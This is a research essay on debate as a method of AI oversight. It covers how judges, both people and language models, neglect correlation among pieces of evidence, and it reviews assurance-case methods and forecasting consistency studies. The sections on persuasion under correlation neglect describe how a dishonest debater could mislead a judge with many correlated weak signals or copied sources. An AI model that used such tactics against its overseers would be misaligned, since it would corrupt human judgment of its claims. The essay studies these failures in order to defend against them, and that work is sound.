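*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) measured such an error for two automatic checkers of Verilog, a chip design language. One checker tests candidate designs and the other reasons about them, but both read the same written requirements. On 533 problems with at least one right and one wrong candidate, both checkers chose a wrong one 16.1% of the time, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent. The gap was similar on another benchmark, so a judge who used these checkers could raise the default by a factor of about 1.7. Joint failures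 were most common for designs whose requirements often leave some behaviour unstated, so an opponent could cite those omissions as a specific cause of dependence.

AISI lists a related conjecture as an open problem. It formalizes the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Even if that is true, a debater may be unable to find the reason or explain it to the judge.

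### Drawing the dependence

Safety engineers can make claims about dependence explicit. They support the claim that a system is safe with an "assurance case", a tree of subclaims that ends in evidence. When several pieces of evidence for one claim aren't independent, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest modelling them with a Bayesian network. In this diagram, arrows run from each statement to the statements it directly affects, and a table for each statement gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) attaches such networks to the places where a safety argument relies on evidence.

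For the nine studies, the diagram has a database with an arrow to each study. It needs one probability for the database and two for each study, or 19 numbers, compared with 1,023 for a full joint distribution over the ten statements. The opponent can challenge any of these numbers. They can also challenge a missing arrow, because a debater who leaves out the database is claiming that it doesn't matter. The nine marginal probabilities would be correct with or without the database in the diagram, so the judge has to ask what else could affect several studies at once.

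A diagram can also represent exclusive flaws. An honest opponent can draw a single unknown, "which step is false", with an arrow to every step, and give each possible answer the same probability. The dishonest debater can draw a common cause that makes all the steps fail together. The two diagrams differ on whether one step being false means that another is false as well, which the judge may be able to investigate.

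*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that gives an opponent more to question. For every step of the argument, the author has to state:

- whether the claim needs all its subclaims or only some of them
- how much each subclaim affects the claim
- how likely the claim is to be false even if every subclaim that it needs is true

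The last number would help against nine true statements of the form "study 1 reports that the drug works". A debater who sets it to zero claims that true reports guarantee an effective drug, and the opponent can dispute that claim directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend relying on exact probabilities, but they find it useful to vary them and see how the result changes. If a fault in the database makes all nine studies wrong, and each study stays 80% reliable overall, the majority is wrong 2.6% of the time at a fault rate of 1%, 5.7% at 5%, and 10.1% at 10%. The debaters then know that the fault rate is worth arguing about. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend searching for doubts systematically and building a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to do both.

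### Which default to use

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how much the default can matter. They examined the claim that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days, which is part of an argument that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The claim requires seven components to hold, and they gave each an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 17%. The result is 0% in the worst case, where the doubts never overlap, and 60% if they overlap as much as possible. If each component is 99.3% likely, however, multiplication and the worst case both give about 95%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

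Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, staff and research may support detecting attacks, updating the safety case and shutting the system down. These components could therefore fail together, which would make the claim that all of them hold more likely than multiplying their probabilities suggests. For a claim with two sources of evidence, they propose letting the developer gain extra confidence by arguing that the sources rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. Under this approach, the judge assumes the worst until the claimant gives a good reason not to.

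The table compares the three defaults on earlier examples.

| Argument | True probability | Assume independence | Assume the worst | Burden on the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 steps, exactly one false | 0% | 36.5% | 0% | 0%, or up to 98.4% if the judge believes a lie |
| 300 steps that stand or fall together, each 99% likely | 99% | 5% | 0% | 99% if the claimant can show this |
| Nine independent studies, each 80% reliable | 98% | 98% | 64% | 98% if the claimant can show independence |
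| Nine such studies that all fail together | 80% | 98% | 64% | 64%, or 98% if the judge believes a lie |

Suppose the judge accepts conclusions that look at least 90% likely. If the judge assumes independence, they accept the nine studies that fail together and reject the reliable calculation. If they assume the worst about dependence, they avoid every false acceptance here but also reject both sound arguments. If the burden of proof is on the claimant, the judge can accept both, but errors then depend on how well the debate exposes false statements about dependence. Independent studies may still lose, because their defender has to show that no common cause exists.

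A judge could choose the starting probability according to the aggregation rule. When a majority of the subclaims must hold, assuming independence favors the claim, so it makes sense to start from worst-case dependence. When all the subclaims must hold, multiplying their probabilities can overstate the conclusion's probability by at most 37 percentage points, so the judge can start from the product. In both cases, a debater who wants a higher figure has to justify it.

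An honest opponent may know that a long argument contains a flaw but be unable to explain why. Under this rule, the opponent no longer has to persuade the judge, because the product of the marginal probabilities, if they are correct, is already too low for the argument to succeed. A sound argument with the same marginals also fails unless its defender can show what the steps have in common.

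## Whether people and language models notice dependence

A judge has to multiply the marginal probabilities to use their product as a starting point, and has to discount nine studies after hearing that they share a database. Experiments suggest that people often do neither, even when they have all the information they need.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number in each of ten rounds. Four computers each produced a noisy signal of the number. Everyone saw the first signal directly and heard about the other three from intermediaries. For 47 people, the intermediaries passed them on unchanged. For another 47, each intermediary reported the average of one of the three signals and the first signal, so the first signal influenced all four figures. The instructions explained the procedure.

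In one round of a later version, for example, one group of 48 people saw four separate signals (810, −822, −99 and 409), which average 74.5. Another group of 48 saw overlapping reports (810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5), which average 442.25. That average gives the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The second group could have recovered the original signals by doubling each of the last three reports and subtracting 810, but its median estimate was 208.5, compared with 75 in the first group.

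Enke and Zimmermann measured this neglect on a scale where 0 means a person fully corrected for the overlap and 1 means they treated the reports as independent. In the main experiment, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with separate signals. The table shows how the figure for overlapping reports changed in other versions of the experiment.

| Version | People | Median neglect |
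|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 47 | 0.68 |
| Three times the stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
| Trading in an experimental market | 144 | 0.69 |
| Fewer signals and reports | 47 | 0.00 |
| Rounds alternate between overlapping and separate reports | 47 | 0.02 |

Estimates didn't improve with higher stakes or over the ten rounds. Reducing the number of reports eliminated the median error, although individuals still varied widely. Alternating the two kinds of round, which drew attention to the difference between them, also eliminated the median error. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants had the necessary mathematical skills but approached the problem in the wrong way. Participants also didn't simply take every number at face value, since the median neglect was zero when the intermediaries multiplied the signals instead of mixing them.

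These results are encouraging for the question added in the 2020 debate rules, because an opponent who points out a shared database draws the judge's attention to the overlap. They also suggest that a dishonest debater can cite so many studies that the judge stops thinking about how they are related. A debate judge is also worse off than the participants were, because nobody has told the judge how the evidence came about.

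### Overestimating the chance that everything holds

People make a different mistake when a conclusion needs every subclaim to hold. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a bet on one simple event and a bet on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven independent events that each have a 90% chance of happening have only a 48% chance of all happening, but someone with this bias may prefer a bet on all seven to a bet on a coin toss.

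This makes exclusive flaws more dangerous than they looked earlier. If exactly one of 64 steps is false and each step has a 98.4% probability of being true, multiplying those probabilities gives about 37%, so a judge who accepts only conclusions above 50% would reject the argument. But if the judge relies on an overall impression that falls halfway between 37% and 98.4%, the conclusion will seem about 67% likely, and the debater will win without having to claim that the steps are either all true or all false.

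Experience with single subclaims may not stop judges from overestimating how likely the subclaims are to all be true. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with single events helped people tell likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they still overestimated the combinations. A safer design would have a computer multiply the probabilities and let the judge decide only whether a debater has justified using a different number from the product.

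The bias is not always harmful. If one program carries out all 300 steps of a calculation, the probability that they are all correct is close to the probability that a single step is correct. But a judge could reach that answer without understanding the dependence, and would then give the same answer for 300 steps whose flaws are mutually exclusive, where it would be wrong.

### A theorem about persuasion

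Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, worked out how far someone can exploit a person who ignores correlation. In their model, a sender commits in advance to a number of signals and to how they will depend on the truth and on one another. The receiver knows exactly how reliable each signal is but updates as if the signals were independent given the truth.

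The easiest case is a sender who wants the judge to hold the same belief whether or not the claim is true, such as a debater assigned to defend it. Suppose the claim is initially 20% likely, and the judge will accept it at 50%. The debater offers evidence that always supports the claim if it is true and sometimes supports it if it is false. A single piece of evidence will convince the judge only if it supports false claims at most 25% of the time, so the debater can get at most 25% of false claims accepted.

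Suppose the debater offers ten pieces of evidence that each support a false claim 87% of the time. Each piece is very weak, and the debater says so. The judge treats them as independent and calculates that all ten would support a false claim only 25% of the time (0.87^10 ≈ 0.25), which is enough to convince the judge. But all ten come from one source and always agree, so the debater gets 87% of false claims accepted. A judge who knew that the ten pieces amounted to one would give the claim only a 22% chance of being true. With a hundred pieces from one source, the debater can get 98.6% of false claims accepted.

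Levy and colleagues prove the stronger result that the sender can bring about a different belief for each possible truth. For example, the sender might want the receiver to believe the opposite of whatever is true. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the sender has three signals that are each right two thirds of the time.

| | In half of cases | In the other half |
|---|---|---|
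| **Claim is true** | All three signals say "true" | One says "true", two say "false" |
| **Claim is false** | All three signals say "false" | One says "false", two say "true" |

When the signals are split, the receiver follows the majority and assigns the wrong answer a 67% probability. The signals split half the time, so they mislead the receiver more often than a single signal of the same reliability, which would do so only a third of the time. A receiver who knew the pattern would never be misled, because the signals are always right when they agree and the majority is always wrong when they split.

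With more signals, each can be weaker and the receiver can be misled more often. In an example by Levy and colleagues with ten signals that are each 60% reliable, the receiver is misled two thirds of the time. Extending their construction to 100 signals that are each 52.9% reliable raises this to 89%. The receiver expects about 53 signals to support the claim if it is true and about 47 if it is false. When the claim is true, the sender makes exactly 47 signals support it in 89% of cases and all 100 support it in the rest, so each signal is still right 52.9% of the time. As the number of signals grows, the sender's chance of producing the desired belief approaches 100%.

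If the signals always agree, as copies of a single signal do, the sender can make the receiver believe the opposite of the truth at most half the time. Doing so more often requires signals that disagree in a planned way.

### How close the theorem comes to debate

The receiver's knowledge in this model matches what scores on single subclaims can guarantee. If a debater is calibrated, the judge knows how reliable each piece of evidence is but not how the errors coincide. The theorem shows that correct marginal information puts no limit on how badly a judge can be misled, provided that the other conditions hold:

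- The sender can use as many weak signals as they like.
- The sender can choose how the signals depend on one another.
- The receiver ignores dependence completely.
- Nobody tells the receiver about it.

A debater meets some of these conditions better than others. Training over many questions could produce a fixed way of choosing evidence, which would serve as the sender's commitment. But a debater usually cannot decide what studies will find, only which ones to cite. It can easily cite ten papers that rely on one source, but it would find it much harder to arrange for exactly 47 of 100 papers to support a true claim. The simpler version with copies is therefore the more realistic threat.

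Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case and leave open what happens if the receiver notices some of the correlation. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's study did notice some. The researchers sorted 94 people who had seen overlapping reports into two types. About 17% made almost no systematic error, and the rest had an average neglect of 0.79, which is less than the complete neglect that the theorem assumes.

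Debate also has an opponent, who can tell the judge that ten papers amount to one piece of evidence, but competition alone may not be enough. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (2021) models competing political campaigns and finds that campaigners can manipulate voters who understand how informative each campaign is separately. An opponent has to make the judge see the correlation, which offering more evidence for the other side doesn't do.

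### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

A language model acting as judge or debater should at least give "A and B" a probability that is consistent with its probabilities for A and for B. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested this kind of consistency with questions about stock returns, asking each question in a separate session so the model couldn't see its other answers.

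In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 40.00% to a small fall in a stock's price, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either one. The first two figures add up to 78.33%, so the third is 3.34 points too high. Moving each number by about 1.1 points would make them consistent. Andrews and Sarkar use the smallest such correction as their measure of inconsistency. It equals the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers.

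The study tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on 14 questions about the next day's return for each of 100 stock-date pairs. The average correction ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

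Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once, including joint probabilities such as the chance that both would fall sharply. Adding 16 joint questions increased the average correction by 0.24 points. Extra questions can only increase this measure, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four marginal and four joint probabilities. The correction was 0.10 points larger when the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the marginals than when they didn't, and 0.21 points larger in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

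These errors are small, and GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that Andrews and Sarkar tested on joint questions. Stronger models may do better or worse. The more practical finding is that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Telling the model that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made it much less consistent, and even a mention of morning coffee had a measurable effect. When the model answered all 14 questions about a single stock in one response, the inconsistency almost vanished.

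This result is a reason for debate protocols to ask for all the probabilities in one statement. The estimator in the July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate already does this by giving a whole joint distribution. The result also weakens cross-examination with saved copies. Two copies of an honest debater may contradict each other because their questions differ in some irrelevant detail, so a judge who treats every contradiction as a lie will punish honest debaters too. Asking the same question several times wouldn't reliably expose the problem, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five attempts.

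### Whether a model updates by the right amount

A model whose answers are consistent with each other can still be wrong about the dependence between claims. Checking a conditional probability against the truth requires many real-world cases in which the condition holds, and there are rarely enough.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used simulated worlds to find the true probability of one event, B, given another, A. They ran eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game, with five computer-controlled civilizations in each, and paused each game at turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers and counted how often B happened in the continuations where A did.

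Each of 24 language models read a report on the game and gave a probability for B. The model was then told that A would happen and gave a new probability. In 185 of the 400 tests, learning A should have changed the probability noticeably, and in those the models moved it in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time.

The models were much worse at judging how far to move their forecasts. Learning A made the forecasts no more accurate on average, and only seven of the 24 models improved. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from the average squared errors.

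| Forecast of B after learning A | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average language model | 35 points |
| How often similar events happened in other games, ignoring A | 25 points |
| True probability of B, ignoring A | 12 points |

No model beat the simple forecast in the middle row. The last row shows that most of the models' error came from a poor initial estimate of B. A perfect marginal forecast of B, which ignores A, would have been only about 12 points off. The test is therefore stronger evidence that models misjudge these games than that they misjudge dependence. Updating on A should still have improved the forecasts, but on average it didn't, and it did the most harm when A and B concerned the same quantity.

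Lee and colleagues limited the models' reasoning, using the lowest available setting where they could. The models also saw only a written report, while the true probabilities came from the complete state of the game. Both choices may have made the results worse than current models can achieve.

Models did better when the report described how one thing would affect another. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues told them that a vaccine would reach 25%, 50% or 90% of the population and cut the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This suggests that an opponent should explain why two subclaims are related instead of just asserting it, although predicting the effect of an action is different from learning a fact.

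### Results from 2024

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports the main earlier test of conditional probabilities. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models separately for the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of A and B together, and checked whether the answers obeyed the chain rule.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 41% of questions from forecasting websites and 66% of questions based on news articles. It failed if its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its opposite. It also failed a weaker check about a quarter of the time. That check required only that the probability of "A and B" lie within the limits set by the separate probabilities of A and B (the Boole–Fréchet bounds).

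The model also failed more than half the time when the two questions were paraphrases of each other, so these failures don't show a special difficulty with dependence. The chain-rule check was still a good guide to accuracy. On the questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between a model's chain-rule violations and its Brier score was 0.92, though Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models.

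They also tried to correct a model's answers by making them consistent with its answers to related questions. This improved consistency on the targeted checks, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or forecast accuracy. A debater trained to pass a chain-rule check might similarly learn to give matching numbers without learning how the subclaims are related.

*ForecastBench* (2024) compared models with people on pairs of real events. Models had to forecast all four combinations of each pair, such as A happening without B, according to slides from ForecastBench (2025). Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, forecast only the single events, and the researchers multiplied their probabilities as if the events were independent. With the combinations included, the best model had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for the superforecasters. On single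 questions alone, the gap was smaller, at 0.122 against 0.096.

Models have since become much better at single questions. Lee and colleagues cite a July 2026 report that models have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. That doesn't show whether they have also caught up on combined questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described the benchmark's rounds in 2025 and listed 250 questions from data series and 250 from prediction platforms, but no combined ones.

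In both the 2024 comparison and the FreeCiv test, a forecast that ignored dependence beat language models that could have accounted for it. A judge should therefore not replace a product of good marginal probabilities with a model's joint estimate just because the model was asked to consider dependence.

### A test with planted dependence

These studies measured how people and models handle dependence when nobody is arguing about it. None of them had anyone judge a debate, so they can't show how much an honest opponent helps or a dishonest debater hurts.

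Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments that would come closer. One would test directly whether AI agents can combine uncertain subclaims correctly, using sets of correlated events. The other would develop new oversight protocols for correlated subclaims and compare them with existing ones. People without expert knowledge would use each protocol on tasks with complicated patterns of dependence. The tasks would be hard for these people but easy for experts, so the researchers would know the right answers. Completed research projects could also serve as tasks, if their results appeared after the AI agents' training data ended.

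A debate experiment could combine this proposal with Enke and Zimmermann's design. In every debate, judges would see nine studies with the same stated reliability. In some debates the studies would be independent, and in others they would share a database the experimenters had made faulty. One group of judges would see debates limited to discussing individual studies, and another would see debates where the opponent could choose the added question and argue about the database. With about 93 judges in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the added question reduced the share of judges who accept a false conclusion from 50% to 30%.

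Simulated worlds could support a larger test. With 1,000 continuations of the same game, researchers can count how often all the subclaims in any set are true and how often a conclusion follows under any aggregation rule. They could then score a debater's marginal probabilities and the judge's final probability separately, which is impossible in an ordinary debate where nobody knows the right answer. Rare combinations would need more continuations, because a joint failure with a probability of 0.1% would occur about once in 1,000.

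Such an experiment would also need sound arguments in which an opponent falsely alleges a shared flaw. Otherwise, judges who believed every allegation of dependence would get a perfect score.
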